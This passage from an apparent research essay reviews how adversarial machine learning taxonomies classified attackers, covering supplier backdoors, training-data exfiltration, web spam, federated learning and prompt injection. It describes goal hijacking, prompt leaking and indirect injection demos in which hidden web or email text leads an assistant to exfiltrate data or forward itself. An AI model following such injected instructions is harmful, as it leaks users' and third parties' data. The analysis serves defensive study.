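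They tested this on a model that classified photographs of faces by gender. They reduced each pixel to one of 16 shades of grey, which takes four bits, so a face of 50 by 50 pixels needed 10,000 artificial inputs. By adding 170,000 of these to about 57,000 real photographs, they recovered 17 faces. The model's accuracy fell only from 97.44 to 96.94 per cent.

The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues has no obvious place for the attack on the parameters' last bits. Their causative attacks work by influencing the training data, but this provider leaves the data alone and changes the parameters after training. The 2018 survey's category for tampering with the learning algorithm fits better, although it would also include an employee who sabotages the code.

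### Malicious suppliers in a catalogue of 2019

Both of these attacks appear in a general list that researchers from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published in November 2019. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, catalogued 11 intentional attacks and six unintended failures for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. Three of the attacks concern the supply of models:

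- A malicious provider recovers a customer's training data, as in the work of Song and colleagues.
- An attacker tampers with a model that other developers download.
- A malicious provider builds a backdoor into a model, as in *BadNets*.

Two of these entries define the attack partly by the attacker's role. The catalogue also records whether each attack violates the traditional notion of authorised access. The answer is "no" for the first seven attacks, which include poisoning and altered inputs, because the attacker sends data much as a legitimate user would. It is "yes" for the three supply attacks, on the grounds that a trusted party is misusing its access.

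Siva Kumar and colleagues add that a contract between the provider and the customer may determine whether there has been a violation. They also ask whether a model repository that fails to check for tampering has neglected a duty of care, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses a corrupted model is liable to customers. Answering these questions requires knowing who the parties are and what they owe each other, which can't be determined from an attacker's technical capabilities.

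The catalogue applies the idea of a trusted party inconsistently. Its last attack exploits an ordinary software bug by sending a corrupt image to a recognition system. A stranger could do this, but the explanation again refers to a trusted party misusing its access. Microsoft's web version of the catalogue keeps the yes-or-no answers and drops the explanations. Siva Kumar and colleagues also treat the mismatched checksum in the Caffe collection as a sign of tampering, although Gu and colleagues had suspected the model's author forgot to update it.

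In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, welcomed the catalogue but criticised its treatment of access. In one of the catalogue's examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image to change a model's diagnosis, supposedly without special privileges. Shostack objected that the attacker would need write permission to put the altered image back into the clinic's image store. He recommended a diagram of the system that shows where the attackers are. In this example, it would distinguish a technician who can already write to the store from an outsider who would have to break in.

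Shostack also asked for other ways of grouping the attacks, because the people who worry about leaks of training data are often not the people who manage software dependencies. In its companion guide, Microsoft told engineers to change how they view trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and to consider where training data comes from. This puzzled Shostack, who thought an ordinary threat model should track those boundaries anyway.

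The catalogue has no separate entry for content authors. The nearest case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter. Tay learned from its conversations with users, and some of them corrupted its later replies to others. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as poisoning and note that the attacker had to be a user of the platform.

### Page authors and search engines

Web spam is the practice of designing web pages to rank higher in search results than they deserve. A page's author might repeat popular search terms, add words that visitors can't see, or set up many other pages that link to the first one. Dalvi and colleagues mentioned such webmasters in 2004 as one reason to study adversaries.

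Web spam involves three parties. The page's author wants visitors, the searcher wants a useful answer, and the search engine's owner wants searchers to keep coming back. The author does not use the search engine to carry out the attack and may never communicate with the searcher. The engine collects the page by itself and later shows it to the searcher. This makes web spam more like indirect prompt injection than e-mail spam is, since an e-mail spammer chooses the recipients and sends them the message.

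An author can also affect how a search engine ranks other people's pages. If the engine counts links as recommendations, a group of authors who link to one another can push an honest competitor down the list. The competitor, who is also a content author, is then a victim along with the searcher.

Web spam still causes a ranking error, which a taxonomy of misclassification can describe without mentioning the page's author. In the scheme of Barreno and colleagues, raising an undeserving page would be an integrity attack. The general taxonomies did not give the page author a separate role. The closest match is the class of outsiders in the 2018 trust model, but this class also includes people inside the enterprise who have direct access to the system.

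### Service providers who cause the harm

In all these cases the company that runs the system is a victim or an honest bystander. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argued in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that the company itself may be the source of harm. They discussed "optimization systems", including navigation apps, ride-sharing services and advertising networks, which use continual feedback to pursue a goal such as profit. Methods for making algorithms fairer usually rely on the service provider to apply them, and Overdorf and colleagues questioned whether providers have the incentives or the means to do so.

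One of their examples is Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers through streets unsuited to heavy traffic. Residents suffer from the traffic even if they do not use the app, and Waze has no explicit way of getting their feedback. The app may be working exactly as designed and may treat all its users equally. In another example, a ride-sharing company could give drivers from different groups equal access to passengers while keeping all drivers' wages low, in which case a fairness method would distribute the low wages evenly.

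Overdorf and colleagues object to describing such harms as accidents that result from a badly chosen objective or poor data, because the provider may have chosen the objective deliberately. They therefore call for trust models that do not depend only on the provider, and for protective optimization technologies, which are tools that affected people can use from outside the system. These tools could poison a system's training data or send it inputs that counteract its effects.

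People had already tried this informally. Residents reported false road closures and traffic jams to make Waze send drivers elsewhere. Groups of Uber drivers switched off their apps at the same time, waited for the apparent shortage to raise prices, and switched them on again. AdNauseam, a browser extension, clicks on random advertisements to make advertisers' profiles of its user worthless. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), the longer paper on the subject, developed two case studies, one on congestion from traffic apps and one on credit scores for loan applicants.

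In the game that Barreno and colleagues describe, the residents would be attackers and Waze the defender, because the game measures losses from the defender's side. Overdorf and colleagues reverse this judgement but keep the same techniques. Their proposal does not establish that every such intervention is justified, because traffic that leaves one street moves to others, where people may have no more say than the first residents did.

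This work did not produce a taxonomy of attacks by service providers, and the 2019 catalogue does not include such attacks either. The catalogue defines an intentional failure as one caused by an adversary trying to subvert the system, and a provider running its own system as planned is not subverting it. It classes harmful side effects as unintended failures, the framing that Overdorf and colleagues had criticised a year earlier.

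### Threats by party in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many different owners. Each participant, or client, calculates changes to the model from its own data. A central server combines these changes and sends the updated model back. The clients might be hospitals, or the phones of people who use the same keyboard app.

Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out the threats in a table organised by actor and point of access. It includes these entries:

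| Actor | Point of access | What the actor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who controls a client device | The client | Inspect the messages that the device receives from the server, including versions of the model, and tamper with training |
| Engineers and analysts | The models that training produces | Compare several results, such as models from training runs with different settings |
| The rest of the world | The deployed model | Examine a model that may be on hundreds of millions of devices |

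The paper also discusses malicious servers and administrators. Its table is closer to a threat model organized by role than the older taxonomies are, because it considers the company's own engineers as possible adversaries. An engineer who sees a series of models may learn more than the public can from the final one.

Kairouz and colleagues still distinguish actors partly by capability. Their first actor is someone with full control of a client device, "either by design or by compromising the device". A phone's owner and a criminal who has broken into it therefore count as the same actor. Both can do the same things to the model, but the owner may also be a victim if the server tries to extract personal data from the phone's updates.

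Later surveys of federated learning kept this approach. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) divides threats between the server and the clients and considers honest-but-curious and malicious versions of each. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) lists the actors involved at each stage and notes that researchers usually assume a trustworthy server.

### Which roles entered general taxonomies

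Suppliers are the clearest example of a party that moved from individual papers into a general taxonomy. The attacks described by Gu and Song and their colleagues received their own entries two years later, and supply-chain categories became common in frameworks after 2020. Content authors and service providers had no comparable entry by the end of 2019.

| Role | Where and when | Position in that work | Use in general taxonomies |
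|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner, system provider, consumer, outsider | Papernot and colleagues, 2018 | Trust model of a general survey | The 2019 catalogue does not use the four classes; Duddu and colleagues made the attacker's role a separate item in 2026 |
| Trainer or publisher of a model | Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Attacker in a single paper | *Wild Patterns* counts it as poisoning; Siva Kumar and colleagues give it separate entries |
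| Author of training code | Song and colleagues, 2017 | Attacker in a single paper | Separate entry in the 2019 catalogue |
| Author of a web page | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Example in the introduction | No separate role by 2019; the outsiders of the 2018 survey are the closest match |
| Service provider as the source of harm | Overdorf and colleagues and Kulynych and colleagues, 2018 | Main subject of two related papers | No entry in the 2019 catalogue |
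| Clients, engineers, analysts and the public | Kairouz and colleagues, 2019 | Threat table for federated learning | No such division in the 2019 catalogue; surveys of federated learning still used one in 2024 |

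## Why did the taxonomies sort attackers by capability and not by role?

Researchers explained their choice of systems and tests, but the main taxonomies contain no argument for leaving out roles, so any explanation of the omission is partly inference. Five explanations are plausible: the field's first examples, the nature of a classifier's input, the mathematics, the incentives of research, and a division of labour with neighbouring fields. The mathematical explanation is the strongest because it shows that including roles would not have helped answer the questions the taxonomies were built to answer. The other four explain particular omissions, or why the scheme lasted so long.

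### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

The field developed around products built to keep attackers out, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. The owner of such a product is the defender by design, and the attacker is usually an outsider. A taxonomy that generalised from these products would naturally have two sides.

The researchers' recollections support this to some extent. Biggio and Roli write in *Wild Patterns* that their group was studying how to evade detection in tasks "with a clear adversarial nature", such as spam and malware detection. The altered pictures that drew wide interest from about 2014 came from a second line of work, by Szegedy and colleagues, who wanted to understand what deep networks had learned. They expected the label to change only if the object or its background visibly changed. Security researchers then began treating these images as attacks, although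 the original experiment had no attacker whose role could be recorded.

Serban and colleagues see a break at this point. Earlier papers mostly examined systems that provide security, such as virus detectors, while later ones examined the security of machine learning applications in general. If the founding cases fully explained the taxonomies, roles should have entered them after the break, because a car or a medical system has owners, users and bystanders with different interests. But the main schemes still classified attackers by goals, knowledge and capabilities. The founding cases also involved more than two parties, including the recipients who labelled Hotmail messages and the merchant who wanted a filter to block a competitor.

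The exceptions fit a looser version of the explanation, in which researchers named a party once a new business arrangement made it hard to ignore. Gu and colleagues started from companies' practice of paying others to train their networks, and Kairouz and colleagues started from a system in which many owners keep their own training data.

### Inputs that a classifier could only label

A message to a spam filter usually has one author, and the filter can only label it. If the message contains the words "mark this as legitimate", they affect the message's spam score like any other words. The filter cannot follow the instruction, so it doesn't matter whether the sender had the authority to give it. This explanation is an inference from how classifiers work.

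Voice assistants are a test case because they act on the speech they pick up. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who uses a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a device such as an Amazon Echo unlock a security system or buy something. This attacker is fully a content author, because the device receives words from someone who neither owns it nor made it.

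Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless classify this attack by what the attacker is free to submit. Their scheme has five levels of constraint:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no human could detect | They found no convincing real case |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright detector |
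| Any input that looks or sounds genuine | A hidden command in an advertisement |
| Any input that carries a certain content or function | Spam that delivers a sales pitch, or malware that still works |
| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Other people affect the classification only through these constraints. The advertisement must not sound suspicious because the householder might overhear it. The pirate's viewers collude with the pirate and will put up with a cropped picture, so the pirate can make large changes. In another example, someone posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them. The people who see the pictures are a "neutral third party", and the person harmed appears in the scheme only as content that the attacker has to preserve.

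Producing an input that a machine could act on was therefore not enough to put its author in a separate category. One likely reason is that Gilmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it causes a labelling error. If an advertisement openly tells the device to order a product, the speech recogniser can transcribe every word correctly and the device will still place the order. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker has an easier way to succeed without a labelling error, the game may leave out something important about the system's security. In their example, researchers had designed stickers to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over.

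### Why roles were redundant in the mathematics

The optimisation problem in *Wild Patterns* has no term for the attacker's role. The argument below, reconstructed from that formula and the cost function of Barreno and colleagues, explains why a classifier's defender might not need one.

Let attacker r have an objective A_r, knowledge K_r, and a set Φ_r(D_c) of permitted changes to the starting samples D_c. The best result that r can achieve is

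V(r) = max over D′ ∈ Φ_r(D_c) of A_r(D′, K_r)

1. Neither the learning algorithm nor the trained classifier f uses the identity of the person who supplied the data.
2. The correct label y depends on the content of x, so the supplier's identity does not affect whether f(x) is an error either.
3. The cost C(x, f(x), y) depends only on the input and the two labels.
4. Suppose that attackers r and s start from the same samples and have the same objective, knowledge and permitted changes. They then choose from the same options and get the same score for each one. It follows that V(r) = V(s), and that any attack which is best for r is also best for s.
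5. Any change to the classifier that reduces V(r) reduces V(s) by the same amount. A taxonomy that listed r and s separately would contain two identical entries.

In the linear filter example, suppose that a stranger and the software company that strips out formatting both know the weights and can add up to two words to the message containing "prize" and "transfer". Both add "meeting" and "agenda", giving it a score of 1.8, and a filter that stops one also stops the other.

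Capabilities can also sometimes be ranked. If attacker s can make every change that attacker r can, and the two are otherwise alike, then V(s) ≥ V(r), because s can always copy r. Suppose a colleague who forwards the message can delete one word as well as add two. Deleting "prize" and adding "meeting" and "agenda" brings the score down to 0.0. If the company lowers its threshold from 2.0 to 1.5, it blocks the stranger's best version but not the colleague's. A threshold low enough to block the colleague's version would also block the stranger's, so the company needs to test only the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues use this ordering to check published results. If a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, which they call "hardness inversion", the tests were probably inadequate. Roles can't be ranked this way, because a supplier may be stronger than a user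 in one system and weaker in another.

The argument depends on at least four assumptions.

The argument requires the correct label to depend on content alone. "Your invoice is attached" may be legitimate when it comes from the company's printer and spam when it comes from a stranger. The argument still holds if the designer includes the sender's verified address in x and treats it as something the attacker cannot change, but the sender's identity is then part of the input. This is harder to do for a language model's prompt, where whether to follow an instruction can depend on who wrote it.

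The objective A must include everything that matters to the attacker. An employee who tampers with mail risks losing a job, while a spammer abroad may risk nothing. If A counts only the classifier's errors, the two look equally dangerous even though the employee is much less likely to attack.

Everyone's losses must also be measured from a single point of view, as they are in Barreno and colleagues' game. This assumption fails when a label that suits the company harms its customers.

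Finally, sorting attackers by capability is enough only if the defender wants a better classifier. A defender who would rather use contracts, disciplinary rules or access controls also needs to know which party has the capability.

The pre-2020 exceptions tend to occur where one of these assumptions fails. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave malicious suppliers their own entries in a catalogue written partly for lawyers and policymakers, who deal with contracts and liability. Overdorf and colleagues rejected the single point of view when they took the side of residents against a navigation app. *Wild Patterns* kept all the assumptions and, as expected, classified backdoors planted by suppliers as poisoning.

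### Attacks that researchers could compare

Competition among researchers gave them a further reason to leave roles out. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed papers on defences against small changes to inputs and found that well over fifty of them used much the same rules. The attacker receives an input x drawn at random from the data, and adds a perturbation δ whose size, measured by a mathematical norm, is at most ε. Many of the papers search for an approximate solution to

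δ* = arg max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where L is the model's loss. They then report how often the model misclassifies x + δ*. Two papers that use the same images, norm and ε can compare their results directly, and a sentence about who the attacker is would not change either number.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the rules, also co-wrote the 2018 critique, which directly states the motive for this choice. According to the critique, he and his colleagues had intended "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy" and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the solutions did not. When they altered only the background of images of handwritten digits, a leading defence that was still unbroken under the standard rules failed every time. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts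 to cause an error.

Papernot also noted in 2018 that early work on evasion, such as Lowd and Meek's, had considered what an attack requires of the attacker, while most recent work had not. He thought the most likely reason was the surge of interest in image classifiers, whose inputs are often quick and easy to alter.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine learning systems with millions of users. They found that most of the relevant attackers could not make small changes to a model's input, and would not have limited themselves to small changes if they could. They objected that benchmarks keep the attacker's capabilities fixed, whereas real attackers adapt. Their own account of threat modelling starts with "who might want to abuse the system" before turning to capabilities.

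*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed research on adversarial machine learning. The gradient in the title is the calculation that shows which small change to an input would most increase a model's error. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that 88 of the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort involved.

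They also looked for real attacks, but in a public database of AI incidents they found none that they could trace to adversarial examples. A security company gave them data on some 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and in a small sample of the rest they found tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winner the last, a difference in time that a query count does not capture. None of this proves that real attackers never use gradients, and they acknowledge in their slides that "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and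 colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that attackers have used gradients to evade intrusion detectors.

There is little sign that practitioners asked for a different kind of taxonomy. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at some of them one person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.) The interviewers read out a list of 11 attacks and asked which would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and four chose backdoors. None chose a supply chain attack or a malicious provider who recovers training data. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number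 of organisations, so at least one count is wrong.

Ten of the organisations bought machine learning as a service, which makes the two zeros more striking. One respondent expected the service provider to supply robust algorithms. The result suggests that few respondents thought of a supplier as the most likely attacker, but they could choose only one attack, so it does not show that they considered suppliers harmless. The sample was small, left out start-ups and came mostly from security-sensitive fields. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a separate study of 72 practitioners, in which Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of such threats because developers put functionality first.

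A larger survey compared researchers' assumptions with practice. For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues collected answers from 271 people who worked with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Some of the results were:

| Assumption about the attack | Research papers that make it | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | 13 of 16 papers on poisoning | By estimate, under 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources |
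| The attacker needs 100–1,000 queries to evade a model whose workings are hidden | 8 of 11 papers | 4.8% allowed that number |
| The victim adapts a model made by someone else | 12 of 32 papers on backdoors | 48.1% did this |

All six types of attack in the survey were possible in at least some companies, but papers often assumed the attacker had more access than was realistic. Only 4.1 per cent of respondents let third parties both submit inputs and see the model's parameters, as the most powerful evasion attacks require. The rows on queries and poisoning concern the amount of access, so more realistic numbers would correct them without any mention of roles. The row on adapted models, however, implies a supplier.

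Grosse and colleagues came close to asking about roles. They observed that research usually treats access as something an attacker has or lacks, while in practice it comes in levels. So their questionnaire separated access within a company from access for third parties. The company level combined employees with clients, who may have the same access but very different reasons to misuse it.

Research incentives can only partly explain the choice. The three-axis taxonomy appeared in 2006, eight years before the rush of papers on altered images, so the later benchmarks cannot have shaped it. Researchers could also study roles while using benchmarks. Gu and colleagues measured their malicious trainer's success on standard sets of digits and traffic signs. The incentives better explain why the taxonomy persisted. Even its critics mostly asked for more realistic capabilities. Apruzzese and colleagues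 wanted the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy to reflect the whole system instead of the model alone, but they did not add role to that list.

### Harm by owners as a separate subject

The taxonomies also left out owners and operators because researchers often studied the harm they could do under other names. If an owner learned too much about users, researchers called it a privacy problem, and if the system treated groups unequally, they called it a fairness problem. Using a working system for a bad purpose was misuse, which fell outside the usual definition of an attack.

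Some authors made these boundaries explicit. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues limited their interviews to failures caused by a malicious attacker and did not investigate broader safety failures. Papernot and colleagues left other drivers' safety out of their 2018 survey. As far as the texts show, neither group drew its boundary to protect owners from scrutiny, but both boundaries made it less likely that an owner's conduct would appear on a list of attacks.

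*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) challenged this division. It urged researchers to talk to protesters and others who attack systems "for socially beneficial reasons", and to learn from people working to prevent similar harm from spyware. The comparison is apt because the threat from spyware often comes from whoever operates it.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people whose faces are in a database of banned persons and who try to get past the cameras around a restricted area. Like the residents who misled Waze, they count as attackers, whether the database belongs to a casino that excludes cheats or to a government that excludes protesters from a public square. A taxonomy of capabilities can describe how either group might disguise itself, but in both cases it defines the attack from the database owner's point of view.

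The division of labour is an incomplete explanation. It does not apply to content authors, whose spam was central to the field. It is also partly circular, because researchers could leave an owner's misconduct to other fields only after they had defined an attack as something done to the owner. Nor was the division strict, since the 2018 survey considered users who want to protect their data from a model's owner.

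### The case for sorting by capability

The best defence of the capability approach is that it does not require anyone to guess who will attack. A company that lists its likely enemies may leave one out or be wrong about what an enemy can do. In his 2018 talk, Papernot gives the example of a company that keeps its model secret and assumes that outsiders cannot inspect it. An insider can leak the model, or someone can extract it from a device it runs on. If the company has already tested the model against an attacker who knows everything about it, the test is still valid.

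*Wild Patterns* describes a case where researchers relied on too weak an attack. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion method worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious examples. They suspected that the detector's nonlinear design made it robust. Biggio and colleagues then used gradients to attack detectors of this type and succeeded. They concluded that researchers should test different systems under the same worst-case assumptions. Although the mistake was about the attacker's method rather than identity, a threat model built around the spammers or virus writers of the day can also lead researchers to test against attacks that are too weak.

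Capabilities can also be described in the same terms for different systems. The ability to alter training examples means much the same for a spam filter, a medical model and a car, although different people have it in each case. For some threats, researchers can even prove guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows or can do. Papernot cites differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result.

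This approach has drawbacks. A defence against the worst case may be expensive or may make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in cheaper defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A list of capabilities can also be incomplete. For example, the 2006 category of causative attacks did not cover a supplier who changes a model's parameters after training.

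A company also needs information about roles when it applies the approach to its own system. A researcher can test a filter against altered messages without knowing who might alter them, but the company's IT department has to find out whether anyone can. It will miss the software firm that strips out the formatting unless someone has listed the parties that handle the mail.

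## What changed when language models began to act on text from several parties?

The first widely discussed attacks on applications built on language models came from users, who typed input the developers had not expected. Within six months, researchers had described an attacker who only writes text that the application will later process and never uses the application directly.

### The user as the attacker in 2022

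On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a text into French, instead followed an instruction contained in the text. The next day, the software engineer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He traced the weakness to developers' practice of attaching the user's input to their own instruction and sending the model both as a single string.

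Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped that AI companies would offer a similar separation, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models available then. Preamble may have found the problem before him. According to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022.

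These early accounts mostly treat the attacker as a user. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison worries that a user will find a phrasing that no test anticipated. His *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) also describes a user injecting malicious input, although it once mentions untrusted input "from elsewhere". In that post, he asks whether it matters if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. It often doesn't matter for a translation tool that has one user and cannot take actions.

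On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten the president and to accuse a senator of being a serial killer. They were users in the sense that they wrote to the bot and got replies. But the replies were public and appeared under the start-up's name, so the harm fell on the start-up and on the people the bot insulted.

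In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured two kinds of attack by users on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. In "goal hijacking", the user makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. In "prompt leaking", the user makes it reveal the operator's instructions. With the best settings, hijacking worked 58.6 per cent of the time on the newest model they tested and 13.8 per cent of the time on the smallest, which was worse at following instructions of any kind. Leaking was harder and depended heavily on wording, with a success rate of 2.9 per cent for one phrasing and 23.6 per cent for another.

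The paper's abstract describes its subject as "malicious user interaction". This is direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions that override the operator's. It still fits the older taxonomies' two-party scheme fairly well, with the user as the attacker and the operator in place of the classifier owner. In a prompt leak, for instance, the user obtains text that the operator wanted to keep secret.

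### Instructions in other people's text

In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues pointed out in *More than you’ve asked for* that earlier attacks "assumed that the adversary is directly prompting the LLM" (large language model). In their revised abstract, they also named the role: "So far, it was assumed that the user is directly prompting the LLM." In the introduction to the first version, they wrote more carefully that researchers had "mostly" assumed this, which leaves room for cases such as the Twitter bot.

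Technology companies had begun to connect language models to search engines and other tools, so a model could read pages its user had never seen. Someone who published a critical post about Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, had already affected its output by accident. When asked to look that person up, Bing Chat read the post and gave hostile replies about them. Greshake and colleagues asked what an author could achieve by doing this deliberately, and called the attack indirect prompt injection.

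They sorted the possible attacks in three ways:

- **Delivery.** An attacker can leave instructions where a model is likely to find them, such as on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository. The attacker can also send them, for example by e-mail, or trick a user into pasting them.
- **Threat.** A compromised assistant might take new orders from the attacker's server, save the instructions in its memory for later sessions, pass them on to other assistants or use its tools. It might also leak the user's data or give the user false information.
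- **Target.** The victims may be end users, software developers or automated systems that process data without much supervision.

The 2006 taxonomy classified attacks by how they influence the learner and what kind of error results. The third question here is about the victims' positions, and end users are listed first.

To test the attacks, Greshake and colleagues built a chat application on text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The application could search, read web pages, send e-mail and look up addresses, but all the tools returned content that the researchers had prepared. In one of six demonstrations, a simulated user asked about Albert Einstein. The page that the model retrieved contained a hidden comment, which made up 34 of the prompt's 1,865 tokens (words or pieces of words). The comment directed the model to a second text with longer instructions, and the model then answered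 in a pirate accent.

In a less successful demonstration, the injected text told the model to coax out the user's real name and pass it on through a search query. The models did this poorly and often ignored the instructions until the researchers had the model copy them into its replies, where it read them again at the next turn.

The revised version of the paper covers GPT-4 and two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. The researchers placed instructions in web pages on their own computer and opened them in a browser whose sidebar let Bing Chat read the page. Bing Chat then produced false summaries, suppressed a newspaper as a source and promoted fraudulent links. Injection was also possible on Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but it depended on the surrounding code and was much less effective in larger programs. The revision also demonstrates a worm on the researchers'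 own mail application, in which an incoming message made the assistant forward it to the user's contacts.

None of these tests produced a success rate. Greshake and colleagues explained that the outcome depends on what the user asks first and how the conversation continues, and they left measurement to later work. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt. The demonstrations show that a content author could control an assistant without any access to it, but a company cannot use them to estimate how often a hostile message would succeed against its own assistant. The researchers also avoided planting instructions on public pages, so the tests with prepared content skip the step in which a real attacker must get the model to retrieve the text.

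The new attack changed how people described direct injection. By October 2023, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) was calling it the "classical" scenario, about a year after it was named. That March, a reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) had drawn a more useful distinction between tricks that make a model do what its owners dislike and attacks that make it do what its user dislikes.

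### The application as a function of three inputs

A classifier computes f(x), where x is one message. An application built on a language model can be written as

y = M(s, u, d)

Here s is the operator's instructions, u is the user's request, and d is text from content authors. The output y contains the answer and any tool calls. In the mail example, s comes from the software firm, u is the employee's request for a summary and for replies about Thursday's meeting, and d is the mail. If there are k messages, d = (d₁, …, d_k), and each message may have a different author.

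Willison's 2022 applications have no separate d. He later described them as running gpt3(instruction_prompt + user_input), which is M(s, u). A direct attack replaces u with a hostile u′. An indirect attack leaves u unchanged and replaces one of the messages, so the application computes M(s, u, d′).

The trained spam filter labels each message separately, so a stranger's message cannot affect the label of a customer's message unless the filter later trains on the stranger's message. The assistant reads the messages together, so a stranger who writes d₁ can change what the assistant does with d₂, for instance by making it leave the customer's complaint in d₂ out of the summary.

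The second difference concerns what counts as a correct output. Let t be the sentence "Send the notes from Thursday's meeting to this address", and let + mean joining two pieces of text:

| Where the sentence appears | Input | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| In the employee's request | M(s, u + t, d) | Send the notes |
| In a stranger's e-mail | M(s, u, d + t) | Mention the request, but not send the notes |

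The argument that roles were redundant for a classifier assumed that the correct label depended on content alone. That assumption fails here because the words are identical and only their author's authority differs. The model can't tell from the words who wrote them, and training makes it more likely to respect the markers between s, u and d but doesn't guarantee that it will. By contrast, a database that receives a command and a value separately can't treat the value as a command.

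The assistant can't ignore every instruction in d, because the employee has asked it to answer people who write about the meeting. If a sender writes "please confirm the time," the employee wants the assistant to do so. Her request therefore gives the senders some authority over what the assistant does. The right response to d depends on u as well as on who wrote d.

### One hostile message under the axes of 2006

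Suppose a stranger emails the employee a question about Thursday's meeting and, further down, instructs the assistant to send back the employee's recent correspondence with a client. The assistant reads the email while preparing the summary and sends the correspondence.

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on three axes. The influence of this attack is exploratory, because it does not affect training, and its specificity is targeted, because the stranger wants one person's mail. The security violation is harder to classify. An integrity violation originally meant that a malicious input was labelled as normal, and the assistant has not labelled anything. The privacy category that Huang and colleagues added in 2011 is closer, but they meant information obtained from the learner, and this information comes from the mailbox.

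From the old axes, we can tell that cleaning the training data would not have stopped this message and that the attacker had a specific goal. But the same labels also fit attacks by other parties. The table compares the stranger's message with two other cases in which confidential text leaves the application. All three are exploratory and targeted, and they are also integrity violations if that category is stretched to cover disclosure.

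| Attack | Changed input | Whose authority it uses | Who is harmed | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | u | Her own | The software firm | The firm, by keeping secrets out of the instructions |
| A stranger's e-mail makes the assistant send the client's correspondence | d | The employee's | The employee, her company and the client | The firm, by restricting the sending tool; the AI developer, through training; the employee, if the assistant asks her first |
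| The firm instructs the assistant to copy the correspondence to itself | s | The firm's own, and the employee's access to her mailbox | The employee, her company and the client | The company, through its contract or an audit; the AI developer, by enforcing rules for operators |

Authority has the least precedent in the older work. A spammer who gets past a filter only reaches the inbox. The stranger in the second row has no right to open the mailbox or send mail from the employee's account, but the employee gave the assistant both rights. If the assistant follows the stranger's text and sends a message, it looks to the mail server like any other message she has sent.

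The harm also reaches the client, who never used the assistant and may not know it exists. He is a content author too, and his messages leak because the employee's assistant could read them. The 2010 cost function would include his loss only if the defender put it there.

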